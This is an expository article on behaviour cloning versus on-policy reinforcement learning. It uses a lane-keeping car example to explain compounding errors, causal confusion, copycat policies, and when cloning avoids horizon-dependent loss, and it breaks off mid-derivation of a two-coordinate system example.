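# Behaviour cloning from fixed expert trajectories versus on-policy reinforcement learning: distribution drift, false optima and the choice of reward

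## What do behaviour cloning and on-policy reinforcement learning each optimise?

Behaviour cloning and on-policy reinforcement learning both train a system to do a task that takes many decisions in a row, such as driving a car or writing a long answer word by word. In behaviour cloning, a learning algorithm fits the system to the recorded choices of an expert doing the task. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the system attempts the task itself, a scoring rule gives each step a number, and the algorithm makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Developers of robots and language models use both methods, often starting with cloning.

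### The basic terms, and a car in a lane

Take a car on a straight road. Its *state* at each step is a single number x, the distance in metres from the centre of the lane. Its *action* is a steering correction u, measured as the sideways shift that the correction produces in one step. The next state is

x' = g·x + u + e

The factor g determines how the car's distance from the centre changes when nobody steers. At g = 1 that distance stays the same. At g = 1.2 it grows by a fifth at every step, as it might on a road that slopes away to both sides, and below 1 the car drifts back towards the centre. The last term, e, is a constant steering error, which is 0.01 metres for the learner (the system in training) and zero for the expert.

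The expert steers u = −(g − 0.5)x. Substituting this into the equation gives a next state of 0.5x, so each step halves any displacement, whatever the value of g. With g = 1.2, if the car is 0.8 metres to the right, the expert steers 0.56 metres to the left. Without steering, the car would have drifted to 0.96 metres, so the correction brings it to 0.4 metres.

A rule of this kind is a *policy*. For each state, it gives an action or a probability for each possible action. Here π(a | s) is the probability that the learner takes action a in state s, and πᴱ(a | s) is the expert's probability. Training changes the parameters θ of the learner's policy, such as the weights of a neural network. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the task, and the *horizon* H is the number of steps in the run. If each step has a score, or *reward*, the *return* is the sum of the rewards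 over the run.

Much of what follows turns on the *state distribution*, which records how often a given policy visits each state:

d(s) = (1/H) Σₜ P(sₜ = s)

Here P(sₜ = s) is the probability that the run is in state s at step t. The distribution depends on the policy as well as the task, because each action affects the next state. The expert's distribution is dᴱ and the learner's is dᴸ. In the lane example, the recorded run starts at the centre, where the expert has nothing to correct. The recording therefore contains only x = 0 and u = 0, and dᴱ puts all its probability on the state x = 0.

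The same terms apply to language models. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, treat the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or part of one) as the action. Behaviour cloning is then called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

### The cloning objective

Behaviour cloning is ordinary supervised learning, with recorded states as inputs and recorded actions as labels. Janson and Kakade (2023), in *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*, set it out for M recorded trajectories of H steps: among the policies that the learner can represent, pick the one with the smallest total loss over all M × H pairs of state and action. The standard loss for a policy that outputs probabilities is the log loss, −log π(a | s). It is 0 if the learner gives the recorded action probability 1, about 0.69 at a probability of one half, and about 4.6 at one in a hundred. With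 plenty of recordings the average loss per step settles at

L(θ) = E[ −log π(a | s) ],  s ~ dᴱ, a ~ πᴱ(· | s)

where E means "average" and ~ means "drawn from". No reward appears in this formula. Janson and Kakade assume that the true reward is unknown and that the expert is good, though not necessarily optimal.

L is lowest when the learner's probabilities equal the expert's in every state the expert visits. L exceeds this minimum by the *forward KL divergence*, a measure of the gap between two probability distributions that averages over the expert's choices. For a continuous action such as steering, the policy often outputs a bell curve of fixed width centred on its best guess. The log loss then reduces to the squared difference between the guess and the recorded action, up to a scale factor and a constant.

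A state that the expert never visits has weight zero in L. In the lane example, suppose the learner fits k and b in a linear policy, u = −k·x + b. The recording contains only x = 0, where the squared loss is b², so it determines b but not k. With b = 0, the loss is zero for the expert's own value (k = g − 0.5), for a car that never corrects (k = 0), and for a car that steers away from the centre (any negative k). More recordings of the same kind would not determine k either, since each would add another copy of the same point.

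The learner's steering error also comes from this. Training rarely drives a loss to exactly zero, so the fitted b might be 0.01 instead of 0, and that 0.01 is the e in the equation. The squared loss on the recording is then 0.0001 per step, which looks like an excellent fit.

### ALVINN and the positions a good driver never shows

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), one of the first driving systems to learn by imitation, ran into this gap on real roads. It was a small neural network at Carnegie Mellon University that steered the Navlab, a converted Chevy van. Its designer, Pomerleau, describes in *ALVINN* how he trained the 1988 version on 1,200 simulated images of the road from many positions and angles. The van could follow a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. Pomerleau hoped to train next on real images from a human driver,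 but warned that the network would need examples of returning to the middle of the road after a mistake as well as examples of accurate driving.

The later version learned from a person at the wheel, using the live camera image as input and the person's steering as the label. Since the person kept to the centre of the road, the recording contained no examples of steering back to it. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau added such examples by using software to shift each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven times to the right in steps of 0.25 metres. The 14 extra pictures showed the road as it would look from up to 1.75 metres off the driver's line, each with an adjusted steering label. After about 50 training cycles on a rolling store of 200 such pictures, which took about five minutes of driving at 4 miles per hour,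 the network could drive the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour.

The adjusted labels were calculated from geometry, since nobody had driven from those positions. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, a sister paper by Pomerleau, gives the rule for a variant with random shifts of up to 1.25 metres and rotations of up to 6 degrees. The label is the steering that would bring the displaced van to the point the driver was already heading for, a fixed distance ahead.

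In the lane example, adding a single altered copy, the state x = 0.25 with the label u = −(g − 0.5)·0.25, would leave the expert's value of k as the only one with zero loss when b is zero. This method requires a way to compute what the camera would see from another position and a simple formula for the right response there. Road following happens to offer both, but many tasks have neither. The papers also report no run without the shifted images, so although the reasoning behind them is sensible, we can't tell how much they contributed to ALVINN's success.

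### The reinforcement learning objective

On-policy reinforcement learning starts from a reward r(s, a) and needs no recorded actions. The quantity to maximise is the expected return over runs of the learner's own policy:

J(θ) = E[ Σₜ rₜ ],  τ ~ π

where τ is a trajectory. The general form, which Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give for robots, multiplies the reward at each step by a power of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less; the plain sum is the case γ = 1. Grouping the steps by state instead of by time gives an equivalent expression that is easier to set beside the cloning loss:

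J(θ) = H · E[ r(s, a) ],  s ~ dᴸ, a ~ π(· | s)

A natural reward for the car is −x², which is highest at the centre. This objective now constrains the parameter k, because once the steering error moves the car off the centre line, every later reward depends on how the car steers from there.

The parameters θ enter the two objectives in different places. In L, the recording fixes the states and actions, and θ appears only inside the logarithm, so differentiating is routine. In J, the reward function is fixed, and θ acts by changing which trajectories occur. To increase J, an algorithm has to estimate how the average return changes as the distribution of trajectories changes, usually without a formula for how the car or the road behaves.

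The *policy gradient* answers this in a few lines. The course text Spinning Up, from OpenAI, begins with the probability of a whole trajectory, which is a product of the probability ρ of the starting state, the policy's choices and the environment's responses:

P(τ) = ρ(s₁) · Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Write R(τ) for the return of a trajectory. The expected return is the sum of P(τ)·R(τ) over all possible trajectories, and only P(τ) depends on θ. The derivative of a logarithm is ∇log P = ∇P / P, so ∇P can be replaced by P·∇log P:

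∇J(θ) = Σ ∇P(τ) · R(τ) = Σ P(τ) · ∇log P(τ) · R(τ) = E[ R(τ) · ∇log P(τ) ]

The last expression is an average over the learner's own runs, which means that running the policy is enough to estimate it. Taking the logarithm also turns the product into a sum. The starting state and the environment's responses do not contain θ, so their terms drop out when differentiated, and what remains is

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

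One refinement is standard. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, and those rewards contribute nothing to the average. The reason is that ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's own actions in any state:

Σₐ π(a | s) · ∇log π(a | s) = Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0

Each action can therefore be weighted by Gₜ alone, the sum of the rewards from step t to the end of the run:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ Gₜ · ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

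A step along this gradient raises the log probability of each action the learner took, in proportion to how well the run went from then on. The effect of an action on later states needs no separate term because Gₜ already includes it. Replacing the average with one over a finite batch of runs gives the REINFORCE estimator, which the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) traces to Williams. The estimate is correct on average, but the estimate from any one batch can be far from the true gradient.

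When θ changes, dᴸ changes too, and the old runs no longer come from the current policy, so on-policy methods must keep collecting new ones. A recording made for cloning never goes out of date in this sense. An on-policy learner also has to vary its actions. As Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a policy that always takes the same action in a given state yields no information about the alternatives.

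### Two differences, which can come apart

Behaviour cloning minimises the average of −log π(a | s) over the expert's states, while on-policy reinforcement learning maximises the average of r(s, a) over the learner's states. The objectives differ in whose states are averaged over and in what the learner is scored on. These two choices are independent, and existing methods cover all four combinations.

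| | Score: agreement with the expert's action | Score: a reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert's recorded states** | Behaviour cloning | Offline reinforcement learning on the expert's logs |
| **Learner's own states** | Interactive imitation, such as DAgger, where the expert labels states that the learner reached | On-policy reinforcement learning |

The states used in training determine where mistakes count. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a work on robot autonomy, describes how behaviour cloning measures action prediction on a distribution of states that the robot's actions can change, and how an early error may lead to a state where another error is more likely. On-policy reinforcement learning trains on the learner's own states, so it automatically gives weight to the states its policy tends to reach.

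The choice of score decides what counts as a mistake. A recorded action is generous information, since it names the right answer outright, where a reward only grades whatever the learner happened to try. But log loss also penalises a perfectly good alternative. If the expert always passes an obstacle on the left, a learner that passes it on the right has a high loss and may have an excellent return. And a reward can be wrong in ways that a demonstration is not, because someone has to write it down. (It can also refer back to the expert, for example by scoring each step against what the expert would do in that state.)

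An experiment in which reinforcement learning beats cloning has therefore usually changed two things at once, and one cannot tell from the result alone which helped.

### Cloning written as a policy gradient

The two methods are closer in form than their objectives suggest. Gradient descent on the cloning loss follows the average of ∇log π(a | s) over the recorded state-action pairs, and the policy gradient multiplies the same term by a weight. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) and *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) both treat cloning as a policy gradient on somebody else's data with the *advantage* fixed at 1. An action's advantage is how much better it does than the policy's average action in that state. Real advantages average to zero over the learner's own actions, so the update pushes the probability of some actions up and others down. A constant advantage of 1 gives every recorded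 action the same upward push, including mistakes. Pomerleau had to allow for this in ALVINN by replacing 5 randomly chosen images out of the 200 stored in each training cycle, which kept moments when the driver had steered wrongly from accumulating.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, go further and rewrite the cloning gradient as an average over the learner's own choices. Take one recorded state s with recorded action aᴱ, a finite set of actions, and a learner that gives each of them some probability above zero. Let 1[a = aᴱ] equal 1 if a is the recorded action and 0 otherwise. Then

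∇log π(aᴱ | s) = Σₐ 1[a = aᴱ] · ∇log π(a | s)

Multiply and divide each term by π(a | s), and the sum becomes an average over actions that the learner samples:

∇log π(aᴱ | s) = E[ (1[a = aᴱ] / π(a | s)) · ∇log π(a | s) ],  a ~ π(· | s)

The behaviour cloning gradient is a policy gradient for a one-step task. The reward is 1 divided by the learner's probability of the recorded action if the learner picks that action, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that probability is 0.1. The learner then picks the recorded action in one try out of ten on average and earns a reward of 10 each time, so the average gradient equals cloning's ∇log π. With a reward of 1 for each match, the average gradient would be a tenth of that.

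Cloning has the gradient of a policy-gradient step, but it does not maximise a fixed reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning the reward does not depend on θ, whereas the reward in this identity contains the learner's own probability. Its average value is π(aᴱ | s) × 1/π(aᴱ | s), which equals 1 for every policy, so there is nothing to maximise. The identity holds only if one treats the weight as a constant when differentiating, as Li and colleagues make explicit.

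Wu and colleagues blame the division for much of cloning's weakness. They argue that the weight becomes huge when the recorded action is improbable, which makes training unstable and encourages memorising. Li and colleagues correctly object that the factor cancels against the sampling probability. The gradient of the log loss with respect to the network's raw score for the recorded action is π(aᴱ | s) − 1, which always lies between −1 and 0. Cloning still gives far more weight than a plain matching reward does to the recorded actions to which the learner assigns the lowest probability.

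Wu and colleagues removed the division by multiplying the loss on each token by the learner's probability of that token. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions. Its average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was 15.9% before training, 18.0% after ordinary cloning and 31.6% with the altered loss. Li and colleagues compared the two losses on the same model over three training runs and found 15.4% for ordinary cloning and 32.3% for the altered loss. Wu and colleagues found smaller gains on Llama models, with accuracy rising from 6.3% to 11.0% on the larger one. A plausible explanation is that a model already strong in mathematics loses more than it gains by copying another writer's unlikely phrasing. The altered loss would barely teach an expert action to which the learner gives a low probability, even when that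 action is what the learner needs to learn.

Both losses use the same recorded solutions, so this large gain has nothing to do with whose states the training used. The rewriting doesn't change which states the learner learns from either. Wu and colleagues first state it for a complete answer, treated as one action. In that form the learner does generate whole answers of its own, but only an exact copy of the recorded answer earns a reward. *GFT* (2026), which derives the same identity, describes this reward as extremely sparse. For example, a learner that gives each of 100 recorded tokens a probability of 0.9 reproduces the whole answer about once in 38,000 tries. The other tries, and the states they pass through, contribute nothing to training. In the step-by-step form, the learner samples only the next action, and the text before it still comes from the recording. The car in the lane could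 sample a million steering corrections this way, collecting its reward whenever it drew u = 0, and every sample would be at x = 0.

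## Why do small copying errors grow over a run?

A policy trained by behaviour cloning, or *clone* for short, never matches the expert perfectly. In a task with many steps, an error changes the next state, whereas an error in sorting one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph. The clone may therefore end up in a state the expert never visited. Ross and Bagnell (2010) found in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the gap between the clone's performance and the expert's can grow with the square of the horizon.

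### The quadratic bound

Suppose an expert always chooses the same action in a given state, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Let εₜ be the probability that the clone's action differs from the expert's at step t of the expert's own runs, and let ε be the average of εₜ over the H steps. ε is a cloning loss that counts mistakes instead of using log probabilities. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues sketch the short argument in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020).

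If the clone and the expert start in the same state, and chance events in the environment turn out the same for both, they take the same actions and pass through the same states until they first disagree. A first disagreement at step t therefore happens in a state that the expert also reached at step t, so its probability is at most εₜ.

The training loss puts no limit on what happens next. In the worst case the clone pays the full cost of 1 at step t and at every later step, which makes H − t + 1 steps, while the expert would have paid nothing. Adding up over every step at which the first mistake could come, the expected extra cost is at most

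H·ε₁ + (H − 1)·ε₂ + … + 1·ε_H

If the clone is equally likely to err at every step, this sum is εH(H + 1)/2, which is 5.05 when ε = 0.001 and H = 100. If the mistakes were independent, and each added 1 to the total without affecting the next step, the expected total would be εH = 0.1. A clone that is right 99.9% of the time can therefore do about fifty times worse than it would if its mistakes were independent. Doubling the run to 200 steps doubles the total for independent mistakes to 0.2, but roughly quadruples the total for compounding mistakes to 20.1.

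Mistakes may also bunch together. In the worst case, they all fall on the first step, so ε₁ = Hε and the sum becomes H²ε, or 10 in the example. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) states the theorem in this form, with the clone's total cost at most the expert's plus H²ε. No run can cost more than H, so the bound gives no information once ε reaches 1/H.

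### A fork in the road

A clone can lose the full H²ε even in a problem with only three states, as Foster, Block and Misra note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). Suppose a car starts each run at a fork. The left turn leads to a road where no action loses points. The right turn leads into a ditch, where the car stays for the rest of the run and loses 1 point per step. The expert turns left. The clone turns right with probability Hε and makes no mistakes on the road, so its average error per step over the expert's runs is Hε/H = ε. A wrong turn loses H points, counting the turn itself, so the expected loss is Hε × H = H²ε. With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the clone ends up in the ditch in one run out of ten and loses 10 points per run on average.

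This calculation assumes that the car never recovers from a wrong turn. If it could get back to where the expert would have been within five steps, a wrong turn would add only 5 to the cost, and the expected cost would fall from 10 to 0.5. In general, if the clone always rejoins the expert's path within k steps of a mistake, the expected cost is at most kεH, which grows only in proportion to the horizon.

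Rajaraman and colleagues point out that on Ross and Bagnell's own example, cloning has a loss of exactly zero after a single demonstration. The same is true of the fork, since one recording shows which way to turn. These examples show how much loss a given error rate can cause, but not that cloning would produce that error rate. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore built a harder family of tasks with many states. The right action earns a reward and sends the learner to a new state at random, while a wrong action leads to a dead end with no reward. Any finite set of recordings may miss some of the states, and the clone can only guess in those. For a fixed number of recordings, its worst-case loss again grows with H², up to the maximum of H.

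A clone can also get stuck when each answer depends on the one before. Lecture notes by Vodrahalli (2017), *Imitation Learning*, describe a game with two buttons, 0 and 1. In the first round, the right button is the number on the screen. In later rounds, it is the number on the screen if the last right answer was 0, and the other number if the last right answer was 1. A clone can learn this rule perfectly, but it has to apply it to its own last answer. After one slip, its answers stay wrong until a second slip corrects them. A formula by Kääriäinen, quoted by Ross and colleagues, gives the expected number of wrong answers in this sort of sequence. With a slip rate of 0.001, it is 4.73 in 100 rounds, close to the bound of 5.05.

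### The car that never corrects

The car in the lane drifts in a different way, through small errors at every step instead of one rare blunder. The learner's policy was u = −k·x + b, with the fitted b equal to 0.01 metres. Write a = g − k for the factor that multiplies the car's displacement from one step to the next, once the road and the steering have both acted. Starting from the centre, the displacement after H steps is

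x = 0.01 · (1 + a + a² + … + a^(H−1))

Each step adds a fresh 0.01, and the factor a acts again on everything that came before.

| Learner's policy | Road | a | Squared loss on the expert's record | Distance from centre after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects as the expert does | any g | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.02 m |
| Never corrects (k = 0) | g = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.10 m |
| Never corrects (k = 0) | g = 1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 1.0 m |
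| Never corrects (k = 0) | g = 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.0001 | about 1,378 m |

On a road with g = 1, the clone that never corrects is 1 metre off after 100 steps. With g = 1.1, it is 1.8 metres off after 31 steps, about half the width of a lane. The formula gives 1,378 metres after 100 steps, but the model is no longer realistic at that distance. The policy that corrects settles at 0.02 metres, where halving the displacement removes exactly the 0.01 metres that the steering error adds at each step.

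Developers usually check a clone by its *validation loss*, the average loss on expert recordings kept out of training. In the lane, this loss is 0.0001 for all four rows because the held-out recordings, like the training ones, contain only x = 0, where k has no effect.

According to Shkurti's lecture slides, *Behavioral Cloning vs. Imitation*, Ross and Bagnell ruled out the usual explanations for a model that does well in development and badly in use. Overfitting was unlikely because the error on held-out data was close to the training error, and the network was probably not too small because even a linear policy could work well.

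We need a second number to measure how strongly the system turns action errors into position errors. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) defines such a number, the *amplification index*, for robots whose motors pull towards a target position. It takes the factors by which a single action error affects the position one step later, two steps later and so on, squares them and adds them up. For the car this is 1 + a² + a⁴ + …, with one term per step. Over 100 steps, the index is 1.33 for the car that corrects, 100 for the uncorrected car at g = 1, and about 900 million at g = 1.1. Computing it requires a model of the dynamics, which recordings alone don't supply.

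*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) compares validation loss with the results of 930 runs on a real, low-cost robot arm under four kinds of policy. Two of these, diffusion and flow-matching policies, produce an action by refining random noise, and their loss measures how well they refine it. Over training, this loss and the error in the predicted action moved in opposite directions. For such policies, a falling validation loss may not mean that single actions are becoming more accurate, even before errors grow over a run.

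### Four processes that all go by the name of drift

Writers on imitation learning use "drift" and "compounding error" for several processes that need different remedies.

Errors can add up even when each one is the same size. On the road with g = 1, the uncorrected car moves one centimetre further out at every step, so its displacement grows in proportion to the horizon. The sum of the displacements over the run is 0.01 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 50.5, with the same H(H + 1)/2 as in the bound. A total cost that grows quadratically therefore does not prove that the learner started to make bigger mistakes.

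Errors can also lead to unfamiliar states, where the learner makes bigger mistakes. Half a metre from the centre, the clone's steering depends on whatever value of k training left it with. With k = −0.1 it steers away from the centre, and on the road with g = 1 it performs exactly as badly as the uncorrected car at g = 1.1. This is a simple case of distribution shift, and recordings of an expert steering back from half a metre out would fix it.

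Such recordings would not help with errors that nobody can undo. The expert would be as stuck as the clone in the ditch at the fork, so the only remedy would be for the clone to make fewer wrong turns.

Finally, the dynamics can multiply an error long after the learner made it. At g = 1.1, a one-centimetre displacement grows to 2.6 centimetres after ten steps, even if the learner makes no further steering errors. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) uses the term "exponential compounding errors" for cases where the error over a run is exponentially larger than the error on the expert's states.

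The quadratic bound doesn't distinguish between these, because it assumes the maximum loss at every step after the first mistake, whatever the reason. It is also uninformative for the car. The clone's steering differs from the expert's by 0.01 at every step, and each difference counts as a mistake, so ε is 1 and the bound is trivial. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that cloning can do much worse in such tasks than the quadratic bound suggests, with errors that grow exponentially in the horizon.

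### Clones that repeat their own last action

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates a common form of the problem with a car at a red light. The expert brakes until the light turns green and then accelerates. A policy that ignores the light and repeats the expert's previous action is wrong only once, at the switch, but that is the one step that matters. Over a run of H = 100 steps, its error rate is about 1% on both the training data and held-out recordings. When the clone drives by itself, the previous action is its own, so it keeps braking and never sets off. Here ε is about 0.01 and H²ε is about 100, and the clone does fail for the rest of the run once the light has changed.

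A clone can copy the last action only if its input reveals that action. Two successive camera frames are enough, since they show whether the car is moving. Wen and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which policies did best with the current frame alone, even though a single frame hides useful information such as the speed of other cars. Adding history improved the fit to held-out demonstrations but made the policies' actual behaviour worse.

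de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, gave the more general problem its name. *Causal confusion* (they also say "causal misidentification") means that the clone relies on something that goes along with the expert's action without causing it. Their example is a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A clone that can see the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on.

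Wang and colleagues trained two driving policies with the same architecture in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. One also received the car's past positions.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

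Anyone choosing by validation score would have picked the policy that drove about half as far. The collision counts vary too much to prove anything by themselves, and past positions carry more information than the previous action. De Haan and colleagues ran a cleaner test that varied only whether the network could see the previous action. They printed that action as a small number on the screen of the Atari game Pong, and trained the same network on the same demonstrations with and without the number. The clone trained with the number had a lower validation loss but earned a lower reward.

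Wen and colleagues looked directly for the habit of repeating past actions in six simulated robot tasks. They cloned an expert using two frames of history, and trained a separate network to predict each next action from the previous nine. The clones were easier to predict than the experts in every task. In the humanoid task, the squared error was 0.69 for the expert and 0.018 for the clone. Some clones of a running robot never started to move from rest. This weakens the measurement a little, because a robot that is standing still or has fallen over is easy to predict whatever made it fail.

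Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, use a game simple enough to calculate to explain why a clone doesn't detect that a run is going badly. One of five levers is correct for the whole run. The expert knows which one, but the learner doesn't. After each pull, the learner gets a plus or minus signal that is sometimes wrong. It should be able to find the correct lever by trying different ones and using the signals.

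Suppose one of five levers is right, and the expert pulls it 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time. After each pull, a plus or minus signals whether that lever was right, but the signal is wrong 30% of the time. A clone of the expert pulls lever 1 at random and gets a minus. The probability that lever 1 is right was 0.2 before the pull, and the minus should lower it to 0.3 / (0.3 + 4 × 0.7), or about 0.10. But the clone learned from histories in which the expert chose the levers, so it treats a pull as strong evidence that the lever is right. It weighs 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for lever 1 against 4 × 0.025 × 0.7 = 0.07 for the others, which raises its probability for lever 1 to 0.27 / 0.34, or about 0.79. It then pulls lever 1 again and counts that pull as further evidence, which raises the probability again, a feedback loop called the *latching effect*.

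In the simulations by Swamy and colleagues, a latched clone was right one time in five even after 2,000 steps, no better than choosing at random. Latching depends sharply on the settings. If the signal were wrong only 1% of the time, the clone's probability for lever 1 would drop to 0.08 after the first minus, and it would move on to another lever. A learner that treats its past pulls as its own matched the expert wherever the signal carried any information.

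Researchers disagree about what to call this problem. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) argues that it is distribution shift and has little to do with causality. In the experiments by de Haan and colleagues, the learner could observe every relevant variable, so cloning would find the right policy given unlimited data covering every combination of them. That seems correct, but the condition is hard to meet. If the expert's brake light always works, no recording will show braking with the light off, however long the drive. The levers are a harder case because the learner cannot see what the expert knows, and Spencer and colleagues accept that hidden causes of this kind lead to failure even with infinite data.

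The problem persists in larger models. According to *BPP* (2026), a paper on robots with long memories, most high-performing robot policies still act on the current observation alone, because adding history often makes them worse. Leaving out the history removes one shortcut, but the current image can contain others. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In one task, the robot packs a fast-food order. Every training run began with two burgers on the table, and the operator always packed one before the fries, so a single burger on the table meant the fries came next. When the researchers started a run with only one burger, the models behaved as if they had already packed the other.

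## When does behaviour cloning avoid compounding errors, and when can it not?

The quadratic bound gives a clone's loss for a given error rate, but in practice the error rate depends on how many demonstrations the clone learned from. Foster and colleagues worked out how much a clone loses after n demonstrations, and found that the loss often doesn't depend on the length of the run. Their theorem has conditions, though, and in tasks that don't meet them the loss can grow with the length of the run, sometimes exponentially.

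### Log loss fits whole runs

At the fork, the clone can go wrong only once per run. If it takes the wrong turn in a fraction p of runs, its average loss is at most p times the return at stake, however many steps follow. More generally, suppose returns lie between 0 and R, and the clone has probability p of disagreeing with the expert at least once in a run. The two earn the same return in runs without a disagreement, so the clone's average loss is at most p·R.

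Older analyses bounded the error rate per step, ε, instead of the fraction of runs with a mistake, p. They showed that ε is at most about log N / n, where N is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and then multiplied by H·R to allow for the worst consequences. The bound on ε and the factor H·R can each be tight, but not on the same task. A clone reaches the highest ε by being wrong at every step of a few runs, and it can't lose more than R in any of them. A clone that ruins a run with a single mistake has an ε that is H times smaller for the same p.

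Log loss controls p directly. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product:

Σₜ −log π(aₜ | sₜ) = −log [ π(a₁ | s₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · … · π(a_H | s_H) ]

The product in brackets is the only part of a run's probability that depends on the learner. Minimising log loss therefore picks the policy under which the recorded runs, each taken whole, were most likely. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood, and a standard result limits its error. If the expert is one of the N policies, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the demonstrations,

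D² ≤ 2·log(N/δ) / n

Here D² is the squared *Hellinger distance* between the clone's distribution over runs, P, and the expert's, Pᴱ:

D² = Σ_τ ( √P(τ) − √Pᴱ(τ) )²

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they share no runs. H does not appear in the bound because each demonstration counts as one sample, whatever its length.

For an expert that always takes the same action in a given state, p is at most 4D². The proof relies on a symmetry. We can follow the expert's run and ask what the clone would have done, or follow the clone's run and ask what the expert would have done. Either way p comes out the same, because the two pass through the same states until they first disagree. Moving from the expert's states to the learner's states cost a factor of H in the older argument, and here it is free. The result is

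J(expert) − J(clone) ≤ 8R·log(2N/δ) / n

With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the cloned policy loses at most 0.14·R, whether a run lasts ten steps or ten thousand.

### What the theorem assumes

The horizon can still enter through R and N. If each step can earn a point, R equals H. And if the learner has a separate policy for each step, it has H policies to learn, which makes log N about H times larger. Foster and colleagues give these rates, leaving out constant factors and δ, with N₁ for the largest number of candidate policies at any one step:

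| | One policy shared across steps | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most R | R·log N / n | H·R·log N₁ / n |
| Up to one point per step (R = H) | H·log N / n | H²·log N₁ / n |

The H² in the bottom right corner matches the hard tasks of Rajaraman and colleagues, whose learners had a separate policy for each step. Nearly all practical systems belong in the left column. A language model, for example, uses the same weights for every token. (An expert that randomises needs more demonstrations than the table suggests.)

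Training also has to make the log loss small when summed over the whole run. Foster and colleagues show that stopping early adds a reward loss of about R times the excess log loss per run. An excess of 0.001 per step adds up to 1 over 1,000 steps, and the guarantee is then empty.

To test the prediction, Foster and colleagues cloned experts at several horizons and scaled the rewards so that the expert's average return stayed the same. One task was Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk to the right. The expert was a small neural network, and each clone had the same architecture with fresh random weights, so it could in principle copy the expert exactly. With between 5 and 500 demonstrations and horizons from 50 to 500 steps, the performance gap between clone and expert did not clearly depend on the horizon. In the Atari game BeamRider, with horizons from 50 to 300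 steps, longer horizons helped slightly. They suspect this is because a longer demonstration contains more examples.

The horizon did matter in a third task, where a small language model had to close a string of open brackets in the right order. With the same number of demonstrations, clones did worse when they had to write 40 symbols than when they had to write 10. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task becoming harder, since an expert that closes longer strings needs a more complex network, which means a larger N. The size of the expert's weights did grow with the horizon, which is consistent with this explanation. Even so, "no explicit dependence on horizon" may mean little in practice when longer tasks are also more complex.

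### Steering that is never exactly right

The car in the lane shows the theorem's limits. Its recording determines b in the learner's policy u = −k·x + b, but not k. If training found b = 0 exactly, the clone would stay on the centre line for ever and the unknown k would not matter, because by the theorem a clone that reproduces the expert's runs never reaches states outside them.

But training gave b = 0.01, so p is 1, as ε was in the quadratic bound, and D² has its maximum value of 2. This makes the bound on the loss 8R, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed R.

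Simchowitz and colleagues prove that when actions are continuous, a learner normally gets close to the expert's action without matching it exactly. Suppose a learner uses n exact samples to estimate an unknown function on the interval from 0 to 1, and the function's slope is never steeper than 1. The learner can get within about 1/n of the right value, but the probability that it gets exactly the right value is zero. A language model can avoid this problem because it chooses from a finite list of tokens and can put nearly all its probability on the right one. Rounding a car's steering to a finite list of values doesn't help much, because the rounding error remains and the car's dynamics can amplify it.

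The two papers are compatible because Foster and colleagues assume that the clone can match the expert's actions exactly in most runs, whereas Simchowitz and colleagues study tasks where it can only come close. The theorem doesn't explain the flat results on Walker2d, where the joint commands are continuous and the expert was deterministic, but those results do show that behaviour cloning can avoid compounding errors in a continuous task.

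### Two systems that look the same in the recordings

Exponential error growth is expected on a road with g = 1.1, because the road itself magnifies every displacement. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors can grow exponentially even in a stable system, where the effect of any disturbance shrinks by a constant factor per step, both when nobody steers and when the expert does.

Their proof uses a pair of systems with two coordinates, x and y. One version of the pair has these equations for x, where u is the control applied to x:

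System 1: x' = 1.5x + 0.75y + u

System 2: x' = −0.875x + 0.75y + u

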